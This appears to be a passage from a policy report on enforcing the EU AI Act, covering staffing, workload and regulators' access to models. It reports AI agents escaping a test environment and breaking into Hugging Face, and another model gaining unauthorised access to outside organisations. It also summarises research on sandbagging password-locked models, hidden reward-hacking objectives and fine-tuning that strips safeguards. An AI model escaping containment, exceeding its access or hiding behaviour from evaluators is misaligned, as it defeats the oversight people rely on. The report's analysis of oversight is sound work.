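Naming authorities in law can also leave gaps in supervision. Denmark was among the institute's nine because a 2025 law named its authorities. Yet when the transparency rules took effect in August 2026, the responsible ministry said it was still working out who would supervise them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). A bill to settle this had lapsed when the country held an election in March. The chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council pointed out that a citizen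 who found an unlabelled deepfake had no proper way to complain.

A national authority must go through its country's single point of contact when it asks the AI Office to look into an AI system under the Office's exclusive supervision. In a country without one, the authority can still contact the Office, but it has no formal way to start the four-month period.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

National authorities and the AI Office both supervise what companies have put on the market. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Faegre Drinker's *AI briefing frontier AI models gone rogue*, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. Anthropic reported soon afterwards that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside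 organisations.

No product-safety authority could have used its ordinary powers in this case, because the agents were not part of a product on sale and Hugging Face had not bought a faulty product. The AI Office would have been the supervisor even if the agents had been treated as an AI system, which is how the European Commission typically classifies an agent, because OpenAI made both the agents and the models.

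The subject is squarely within the AI Office's remit. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* calls the incident a real-world example of the kind of systemic risk the Act was written to address. But the AI Office has a difficulty too, because it is unclear when the Act starts to apply to a model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and it defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues from these two definitions that a provider's duties to evaluate a model, secure it and report serious incidents may not apply while the model is still in internal testing.

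Bastians and Herbosch (2026) disagree, concluding in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that this OpenAI incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

The facts and the Act both lend some support to their conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol was apparently on the market already, so the exclusion for models before release would not cover it. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would add little if the duty began only at release. A company could still argue that Article 55 applies only to models within the definition, and that an unreleased model is outside it. This argument would be strongest if every model involved were unreleased.

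Even if the Act applies, a provider must report the break-in only if it counts as a "serious incident". The definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Breaking into a company's servers could qualify, but it is not the most obvious example. Bastians and Herbosch note that OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in anyway.

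The Commission has acted as if it has jurisdiction. In late August it confirmed that the AI Office had sent information requests to providers of advanced models, and Huxiu reports more than 30 recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

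On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open before the end of the month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. OpenAI would have a second argument against a fine, because the break-in happened in July and the Act's fines for model providers apply only from 2 August. If the Commission still imposed one, the EU's Court of Justice would probably have to decide how far the Act applies inside a laboratory.

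## How many specialists the work needs and who employs them

If the Commission opens formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI Office will need people who can test a model and others who can defend the results against the companies' lawyers. The unit that would do most of the testing had about 38 staff when the Office's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. National authorities need some of the same specialists whenever a case about a toy, such as Kumma, requires them to examine the model inside it.

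### The skills behind one evaluation

To find out how much a model would help someone break into a company's network, the AI Office needs a machine-learning engineer to connect the model to a practice network, check that it is running with the right settings and record everything it does. The engineer also has to work on elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. A model that fails a hacking exercise when given a one-line instruction may complete it when given a command line, somewhere to keep notes and a hundred attempts. An evaluator who doesn't try such things will underestimate the risk, because attackers will try them.

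A cybersecurity specialist has to design the exercises and interpret the results. If the model breaks into the practice network, the specialist can judge whether it exploited a weakness that real companies have or only a mistake in the network's setup.

Testing for risks outside cybersecurity requires other specialists. If a model gives instructions for making a toxin, a chemist or biologist has to judge whether they would work, because a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. Testing for loss of control, in which an AI escapes human oversight, requires researchers who can set up situations where a model could switch off its monitoring or hide what it is doing. Testing for manipulation often requires social scientists to run experiments on human participants.

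Even a simple comparison needs someone who understands statistics. Suppose Kumma's model gives bad replies in 2% of conversations with FoloToy's instructions and in 1% without them. The assessor would need about 2,300 conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A laboratory that ran 200 of each would probably miss the difference and might wrongly clear the toy company.

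Some testers also need a security clearance, because only cleared staff can compare a model's answers with classified information about biological and chemical weapons. Lawyers should join before testing starts, because they know which legal duty a result would be relevant to and what records the authority will need if the company appeals.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for contract staff, asks for most of these skills. It describes ten kinds of technology specialist. One works on model evaluations and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Another combines knowledge of AI with expertise in a risk area such as cyberattacks, manipulation or loss of control. The call also seeks lawyers with at least two years' experience (three if they have only a bachelor's degree), paralegals, and operations staff to track deadlines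 and correspondence. Experience in market surveillance, such as inspecting toys, counts as an asset. Applicants do not need a security clearance to apply, although Commission staff need one before they can handle the more sensitive classified documents.

Few people have more than two or three of these skills, so an authority needs a team of several specialists to evaluate even one model properly. Evaluating a second model requires many of the same people.

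### What Article 70 requires

Article 70(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 70*, requires each country to give its national authorities enough "permanently available" staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and computing, cybersecurity, personal data protection, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. These staff must also know the relevant standards and laws. Countries must reassess these needs every year.

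An authority could meet this requirement and still be unable to evaluate a model. Article 70 does not mention elicitation or statistics. It also omits biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control, presumably because the AI Office supervises the models that pose such risks. An authority with a data protection lawyer, a security engineer, a safety inspector and someone with a degree in machine learning would have much of what the article requires. Those four could check a company's documents competently, but they would struggle to find out what a model can do when someone tries hard to misuse it.

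The article also does not specify how many people are enough. CMS counted around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities. If each hired one AI expert, the EU would need about fifty times as many as work in the AI Office's safety unit. Countries will more likely read the requirement as applying to their authorities as a group and put the experts in one lead body. The toy inspectors would then have to borrow experts from that body.

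The most demanding part of Article 70(3) is the requirement that staff be "permanently available". Product-safety authorities are used to hiring a laboratory for each campaign, as they did for the magnetic toys. An authority that hired all its AI experts case by case would probably not comply, although it could still use outsiders to help its own staff.

Under Article 70(6), countries had to report to the Commission on their authorities' money and staff by 2 August 2025, and must do so every two years after that. They must also assess whether those resources are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of member states' representatives and can make recommendations. The article does not require anyone to publish the reports, so the public has no easy way to compare countries. The first reports may also have lacked detail, since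 many countries had not designated their authorities by the deadline. The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the first of the postponed high-risk rules apply.

When the rules became enforceable in August 2026, the European Commission noted that enforcement would depend partly on whether countries gave their authorities adequate resources. The Omnibus put a similar but vaguer duty on the EU. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office must receive adequate resources for enforcement, "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". In practice, the Office still has to compete for money in the annual EU budget.

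### How many people there are

The figures below come from Tech Policy Press, papers of the Bundestag (Germany's federal parliament), and Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

| Body | Date | Staff | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur | January 2026 | 34 | Supervision under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act together |
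| Bundesnetzagentur | Estimated need from 2026 | 43 | AI Act posts, including about 10 in support services |
| AI Office | July 2026 | 145 | All six teams |
| AI Office, safety unit | July 2026 | 38 | Part of the 145 |
| AI Office, regulation and compliance unit | July 2026 | 34 | Part of the 145 |
| UK AI Security Institute | August 2025 | About 250 | Whole institute, including about 90 technical staff |

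**Germany.** Germany's law on AI market surveillance took effect on 29 July 2026. It officially made the Bundesnetzagentur a market surveillance authority, the country's single point of contact and the place to send complaints about AI (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

German bills must estimate their costs, so the one put before the Bundestag gives unusually detailed figures. It estimates that the regulator would need 33.2 full-time posts for its tasks under the new law, 23 of them in the senior grade of the civil service, plus 9.8 posts in support services. Staff costs for the 33.2 specialist posts would be €3.678 million a year, or about €111,000 each. The €524,000 a year that Spain's authority for telecommunications equipment receives would pay for fewer than five such posts.

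The bill estimates only how many staff the work needs. In a reply to the Bundestag, the government reported that on 1 January 2026 the regulator had the equivalent of 34.18 full-time staff supervising companies under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. This is close to the 33.2 posts in the bill, but it includes people who work on online platforms. The 34.18 staff made up less than 3% of the roughly 1,283 full-time staff in the regulator's telecommunications division.

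Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, puts the additional staff for AI supervision at just over 60. If that total includes the 43 posts at the Bundesnetzagentur, fewer than about 20 are left for all the other German bodies involved. Bitkom argues that the authorities will manage only if they use AI extensively in their own work.

Most of these people will probably not test models, because the Bundesnetzagentur also has to answer complaints, coordinate other authorities and advise companies, and a senior civil servant may well be a lawyer or an economist. Even Germany, which has the largest economy in the EU, may end up with only a handful of evaluators.

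Published staff figures for the European Commission's AI Office seem to contradict each other, mainly because they cover different units and dates. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, wrote in a parliamentary reply that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). On 28 July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a figure of 36 for the evaluation unit, almost certainly the same unit. Two days later, a Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the unit had 38.

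The differences are small enough to come from staff turnover, or from whether the count included trainees and staff on loan from national governments. The best figure for the summer of 2026 is probably 38, because the official who gave it also gave a total and the size of the regulation and compliance unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined 71 for the two units, one fewer than the sum of the official's figures. Little had changed by late September, when the New York Times reported that the safety unit had only about 40 people and was still building up the technical knowledge it needed (cited in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

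Virkkunen also wrote that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. This should help with an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, but less with biological risks, which require biologists.

The Commission also wanted 38 extra posts for the AI Office, which adds to the confusion over that number. These posts were a proposal that depended on the 2027 EU budget, but at the end of July ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the Office as already expanding by 38 people. The Commission was still collecting expressions of interest until 8 September, for about 40 jobs during 2027, and reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment.

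These posts may not add much capacity for testing models. The Commission calculated the number in 2025 for a different task that the Omnibus was about to transfer to the AI Office, the supervision of AI systems. It estimated that this task would take 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom could come from elsewhere in the Office, leaving 38. Some of the new staff may well evaluate models, since the call lists this as a possible task for technology specialists. But the posts also include lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, and the AI systems they will supervise include some of the most widely used chatbots.

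The Commission's calculation makes a good case for putting specialists in one place. In a presentation published in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), it estimated that leaving the same supervision with the member states would take 117 full-time staff across the EU, more than twice as many as central supervision would need. Those 117 posts would come to only four or five per country. The Commission was arguing for the transfer, so it had a reason to prefer a high figure. Still, national supervision would plausibly need more staff, because each of the 27 countries would need people who understand the same few companies' products.

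In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had more technical staff than the AI Office's safety and compliance units had in total a year later. The institute evaluates models but does not regulate them. The Office for Product Safety and Standards, which can take a dangerous toy off the British market, would have to ask another part of government for these specialists.

### Why Brussels finds it hard to hire

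The AI Office has grown more slowly than planned. In autumn 2025, Transformer reported that it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. In July 2026, it had 145.

Pay is the most obvious difficulty. Transformer found that recent job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with very little tax. This is a good salary in most professions, but technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the EU's rigid pay scales make it hard to attract people from the private sector.

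Many good evaluators would take a pay cut to work in the public interest, as some at the AI Office have. Simon Möller, for example, came from Google. But a low salary is harder to accept when the job is also temporary. The contracts in the 2026 call initially last one year, and the Commission can extend them to a total of six years at most. Someone who spends two years learning how to test models for an enforcement case could have to leave four years later, and might then join a company the AI Office supervises.

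Applicants must also be EU citizens with full rights, and must know one official EU language thoroughly and a second well enough to do the job. An Irish engineer who speaks only English would not qualify, and neither would most of the people who now test models in London or San Francisco. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the European think tank Interface, told Transformer that there are very few European AI experts. Many of them move to the United States for higher pay or prefer European cities with more AI companies than Brussels. According to Baneth and others, the Commission is under informal pressure to balance nationalities among its staff.

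Applicants register in a database run by the EU's personnel selection office and fill in a separate form for the AI Office. When a post opens, officials search the forms for the best matches and may then invite those people to multiple-choice tests, an interview or both. Passing the tests does not guarantee a job. Transformer reports that some candidates took other jobs while they waited.

The post of lead scientific adviser took especially long to fill. The adviser was to lead the Office's scientific work on general-purpose models, focusing on testing them. The Commission advertised the post in late 2024, and Euronews (2025) reported the following May that it was still recruiting, less than three months before the rules on general-purpose models began to apply. The post was still vacant when Transformer wrote about the Office that autumn, as was that of head of the safety unit. By the summer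 of 2026, according to Politis, Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford, had become chief scientific adviser.

The UK institute avoided several of these problems. It can pay more than the civil service usually does, and it advertises that it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that the government had deliberately kept it free of much of the usual bureaucracy. It also started with £100 million, while the AI Office had €46.5 million. Friederike Grosse-Holz left the UK institute for the AI Office's safety unit, and at least two of the Office's staff joined the institute in 2025.

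A regulator would find it difficult to copy the British approach in full. The institute has no law to enforce, so nearly all of its staff can concentrate on advanced models. The AI Office has well over a hundred responsibilities, by Transformer's count, and companies can challenge its decisions in court, so it will always need a larger share of lawyers and administrators. However, the EU could relax its citizenship rules and pay scales for a small number of technical posts if governments agreed.

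### Borrowing experts from the scientific panel

An authority without its own evaluators may be able to use outside experts. The AI Act sets up a scientific panel of independent experts, and the Commission appointed 60 members for two-year terms in June 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the panel's subjects include systemic risks, evaluation methods and cross-border market surveillance. Members must be independent of all AI system and model providers, which rules out many people with the most recent testing experience.

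The panel can warn the AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

National authorities can also ask the panel for help, and Springlex's *Article 14 Requests for support by market surveillance authorities* (2025) sets out the procedure. An authority sends the AI Office a request that states its purpose and explains why the panel's help is necessary and proportionate. The Office considers whether it agrees, the panel's workload, and whether other countries will still get their share of the panel's time. It must decide within two weeks of receiving a complete request, and a request is complete only once the authority has answered all the Office's questions. If the Office approves the request,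 the Commission appoints three panel members: a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors.

Authorities can already ask the pool of experts for advice, because this procedure is not limited to high-risk systems, unlike the one in Article 75(3) for getting information about a model. But as under Article 88(2), the request must concern market surveillance under the AI Act, so a suspected breach of toy law alone is not enough. The authority's country may also have to pay for the advice, according to Springlex's *Article 69 Access to the pool of experts by the Member States* (2024), though the Omnibus has since simplified the fees.

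The panel is small for the number of authorities it serves. With three members on each request, its 60 experts could handle 20 requests at a time if each worked on only one and none were needed by the AI Office. They are advisers with other work to do, so the real limit is probably lower. Three experts could still be very useful for a few weeks, for example to design the comparison in a case like Kumma or to check a laboratory's report. They would not replace staff who can run thousands of test conversations and still be available when the company appeals two years later.

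### A rough estimate of the workload

Whether 38 people are enough depends on how many models they have to test and how thoroughly. The numbers in this example are assumptions, chosen to show how the workload grows.

Suppose that the AI Office evaluates 20 models a year. This is not extravagant, since it sent information requests to more than 30 recipients in the summer of 2026 and leading providers release several models a year. Suppose also that it tests each model in four risk areas (biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, loss of control, and manipulation) and that each area takes eight person-weeks, for example four people for two weeks. The total is

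20 models × 4 risk areas × 8 person-weeks = 640 person-weeks a year.

If 24 of the 38 people in the safety unit are evaluators, and each works 44 weeks a year after holidays, illness and training, they have

24 evaluators × 44 weeks = 1,056 person-weeks a year.

On these assumptions, the unit can do the work in about three-fifths of its time. It would still have just enough time if each risk area took 13 person-weeks.

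Retesting would quickly use up the spare time, however. Providers update their models after release, and the Office would have to test a model again to find out whether a promised fix had worked. Repeating the full tests once for each model would double the total to 1,280 person-weeks, more than the unit has. The estimate also leaves out the time evaluators spend developing new tests, reading the companies' safety reports and helping lawyers answer objections.

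Specialists also cannot stand in for each other. If only three of the 24 evaluators can test for biological and chemical risks, they have 132 person-weeks a year between them, but testing 20 models for those risks takes 160. They could test 16 models, and the other four would have to wait even if the cybersecurity specialists were free. If one of the three left for a better-paid job, the remaining two could test only 11.

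Evaluating one model takes 32 person-weeks, and the whole unit has 96 in a four-week month. If three providers release new models in the same month, the evaluators can finish all three by the end of that month only if they do no other work and the evaluations happen to match each specialist's available time. A fourth model would have to wait while people were already using it.

A national authority with three evaluators has 132 person-weeks a year, enough for about four models on the same assumptions. That estimate is optimistic, because three people are unlikely to cover all four risk areas. But a national authority would rarely need to evaluate a model so broadly. If each case covered one type of harm in one product, such as unsuitable replies from a talking toy, and took eight person-weeks, the three evaluators could handle 16 cases a year. For the toy, they would need to know about child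 safety and statistics, but not virology.

If all 27 member states had three evaluators each, they would have 81 in total, more than three times as many as the AI Office in this example. Together they would have 3,564 person-weeks a year, enough for 111 full evaluations, but hardly any member state could complete one on its own.

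## Getting access to the model

Even if every member state had three evaluators, they would still need access to the model. An inspector who buys a talking toy bear can only question the model as a customer would. From its answers, the inspector can't tell what the model can do without the toy company's filters, why it answered as it did, or whether its provider already knew about any fault.

The inspector also can't be sure that other customers get the same model. A provider can send different accounts to different versions, and it could give a more careful one to an account it knows is a regulator's. Volkswagen cheated similarly with its diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. Even an authority with much better access should therefore keep an ordinary account under a cover identity, so that it can ask the same questions through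 that account and its official access and compare the answers.

### What each level of access can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs white-box access, along with "outside-the-box" information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access also includes the weights, and lets the auditor watch and change what happens inside the model as it runs. Levels of access between these two are also useful.

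An evaluator can use public queries to find out what answers an ordinary user is likely to get, which is most of what an inspector wants to know about a toy such as Kumma. But if a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, the evaluator can't tell whether it was unable to or a safeguard blocked the answer.

A provider can switch off its filters for the evaluator, or supply a version of the model that it has not trained to refuse. The evaluator can then measure how much the model would help an attacker who had got past the safeguards. These tests don't show how hard the safeguards are to get past, so the evaluator needs the public version too.

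Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on examples that the evaluator chooses. Evaluators can use it to test how easily a customer with the same access could undo the model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that a model does not show in ordinary tests. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do badly at a task unless the question contained a password. Further training on a few good answers, without the password, was often enough to restore the full ability. But a model may also learn something new during fine-tuning, so the evaluator has to work out how much it could do beforehand.

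With the weights, an evaluator can calculate some things that other testers have to estimate by questioning the model repeatedly. For example, if a dangerous reply is 20 pieces of text long and the model assigns each piece a probability of 0.7 once the earlier ones are in place, the probability of the whole reply is 0.7 to the power of 20, or about one in 1,250. A tester without the weights would need to ask the question about 3,750 times to have a 95% chance of seeing that reply at least once. The calculation covers only one wording, so the chance of getting the same advice in some form is higher. The evaluator can also use the weights to compute which changes to a question would make a bad reply more likely, instead of guessing at wordings.

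The evaluator can also look for problems that the model's answers don't reveal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring that developers use in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know this had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Because only one team lacked this access and the other three had both the weights and the data, the experiment can't show which kind of access mattered most. It does suggest that people limited to public queries can miss a serious fault even when they know there is one.

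Internal activity is still hard to interpret, and the weights contain no record of what the company knew. To find that out, an investigator needs the training data, logs of how users and staff have used the model, and conversations with the people who built it. This is often the only evidence that can show whether a provider assessed and reduced systemic risks, as the Act requires. Testing is still necessary, because a company's records contain only what the company noticed.

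The right level of access depends on the case. Tracing the cause of Kumma's bad replies would probably not require the weights. Investigators of the break-in at Hugging Face would most need the logs and access to the staff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, published a proposal that July on the questions outside investigators of such incidents should try to answer and the access they might need.

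### What authorities can demand

A national authority's clearest right to this kind of evidence comes from Article 74 of the AI Act, but it covers only high-risk AI systems. Under paragraph 12, the company that provides the system must give the authority full access to its documentation and to the data that it used to train and test the system, as far as the authority needs this for its work. Paragraph 13 adds the source code, if the authority makes a reasoned request and meets two conditions:

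- it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and
- it has exhausted the tests and checks that it can do with the data and documentation, or they have proved insufficient.

These rights will not apply to toys until August 2028, and even then they would not help much with a bear like Kumma, because FoloToy never had GPT-4o's training data. Source code may also be of little use, because the code that runs a language model is fairly short and similar across models. Most of the differences in how models behave come from their weights. Paragraph 13 does not mention weights, so an authority that wanted them might first have to show that "source code" includes them.

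The AI Office can demand much more, though only from providers of general-purpose models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes powers that escalate in order:

1. Under Article 91, the Office can demand the documents that the Act requires and any further information that it needs to assess compliance. It may talk to the provider first, in what the Act calls a structured dialogue.
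2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from the scientific panel. It can appoint outside experts and require access to the model through interfaces or other technical means, including source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply, to reduce a risk or, in the most serious cases, to withdraw the model.

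The European Commission settled the details of the second step in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can now require access to a model's weights, the computers that host it and its internal state while it runs, up to the full access that the provider's own employees have. This includes most of what Casper, Ezell and colleagues had asked for two and a half years earlier. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could not routinely demand the weights of every model.

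The regulation lets the Commission set a minimum speed for the connection to the model. Without one, a provider could allow only 100 conversations a day, and the roughly 4,600 needed for the Kumma comparison would take 46 days. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise the provider could learn the test questions and train the next version of the model to pass them.

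Neither Article 92 nor the regulation mentions interviews with the provider's staff. The Office can send the company written questions under Article 91, but answers edited by the company's lawyers may leave out problems that an engineer would mention in conversation.

Companies have good financial reasons to comply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusing information or access (1% or €7.5 million), but Article 101 of the Act sets the same maximum for a refusal as for any other breach by a model provider.

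The Commission can use its powers to get information and access before it opens formal proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a breach seems likely at first sight, it can also order interim measures then, such as keeping a model off the market. When the Commission issues preliminary findings, the provider has at least 21 days to reply. The draft had set a minimum of 14 days, which the technology industry association CCIA Europe (2026) called disproportionately tight.

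### The first four months

Before August 2026, the AI Office depended on what companies chose to share. In March, an official said some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

Even with its new powers, the Office regards "technical compliance dialogues" as "a first tool of choice", according to the European Commission. In these dialogues, it discusses with a provider how the company assesses and reduces risks. The Office planned to continue and perhaps intensify them after 2 August, and to use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

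On 24 August, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to at least 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions to the 30-odd companies were about copyright. Only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety, and Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, did not name them. She said the Office had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. The safety questions included how the companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators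 and what they do with outsiders' recommendations. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for ignoring it.

The Commission's public tone became sharper as more details of the summer's incidents emerged. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it could restrict, withdraw "or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In the autumn, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

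In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies. Stanciuc notes that a decision on formal proceedings could be delayed until January. So the Commission has used Article 91 several times but has not announced any demand for access to a model under Article 92. Nobody knows yet how long such a demand would take to enforce or whether a company would fight it in court.

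Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act (DSA). The Commission opened its first DSA case within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

### What companies share voluntarily

Neither the UK AI Security Institute nor its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has the legal power to demand access to a model, so both rely on agreements with developers. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models, but Politico reported the following April that most of them had still not let the UK institute do so before release. In August 2024, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release.

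Access has since deepened. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had given outside assessors early versions of o3 and the versions it was considering for launch. It had worked with government institutes and with private testers such as METR and Apollo Research. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given the two institutes several versions of its models, ranging from no safeguards to full safeguards, along with internal documents about how the safeguards worked.

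Some private evaluators have done more than test models. For its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) read internal papers, got written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers let METR test their most capable internal models and see the raw reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers then approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report.

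### Embedded evaluators

In the autumn of 2026, two developers agreed to give outside evaluators longer-term access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access much like that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't block their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and decides what to publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

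The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look a little better than it is, because bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers over the bank, and the bank can't ask them to leave.

A developer with even a narrow right to redact can remove a lot of evidence from a report. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that November, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That may well be a good reason, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement, and a regulator could hardly defend a decision in court with evidence it had not seen.

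The AI Office is now considering how this kind of access might work in Europe. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, it invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. Applicants submit proposals, and the Office uses these to choose participants and to prepare a document for discussion. Its questions include:

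- whether evaluators should see models that the company uses only internally, training data, logs and incident records, and get advance notice of new training methods,
- whether they should stay permanently, for a fixed term or come back periodically,
- who should judge their qualifications, and whether this could be a regulator such as the AI Office itself, and
- on what grounds a provider may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should show if the missing material affects its conclusions.

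The Office may also discuss rotating individual evaluators and making them wait before they take certain other jobs, because people who work alongside a company's staff for a year may start to see things the company's way. The call does not commit the Office to anything. It leaves open whether embedded evaluation would stay voluntary and whether the Office would see the evaluators' unredacted findings, which would be much more useful than the public version.

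### Demanding access or negotiating it

The argument for compelling access is that a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. The company can also choose the evaluator, timing and scope, and decline to renew the agreement after a critical report. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups add that the most demanding duties under the Act depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about evaluation results and how much computing power they have used.

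One argument for cooperation is that the deepest access so far has come by agreement. An outsider often doesn't know which file to ask for, and a helpful engineer can save weeks by pointing to it. A company that faces a fine has strong reason to answer only what the Commission asked. EU courts have also held in competition cases since 1989 that a company under investigation must hand over facts and documents but need not admit to breaking the law.

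Negotiating access to a model can be slow, as the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could beat humans at finding and exploiting security holes. The Commission wanted access, and its spokesman said it would make sure to get it, if needed, once the August powers applied, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic proposed access for ENISA in late May, but the agency did not start testing the model until September, five months after the announcement. ENISA got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

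ENISA's five-month wait for Anthropic's model shows how much a regulator's access can depend on one company's terms. But OpenAI also gave ENISA its model voluntarily, and did so quickly, so cooperation can be fast when the company wants it to be. It is hard to tell whether the new powers hurried Anthropic, because a US government restriction on the model had ended shortly before. ENISA also got less access than an enforcement case would need. According to Techzine, it is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defensive purposes and has no access to the newer Mythos 5.1.

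An authority that has to make decisions against companies can't rely on goodwill alone, since it most needs access when companies are no longer willing to give it. But the Commission's powers would probably work better alongside voluntary arrangements than in place of them. If embedded evaluators reported a problem in general terms, the Office would know what to ask for and could then obtain the evidence under Article 91 or 92.

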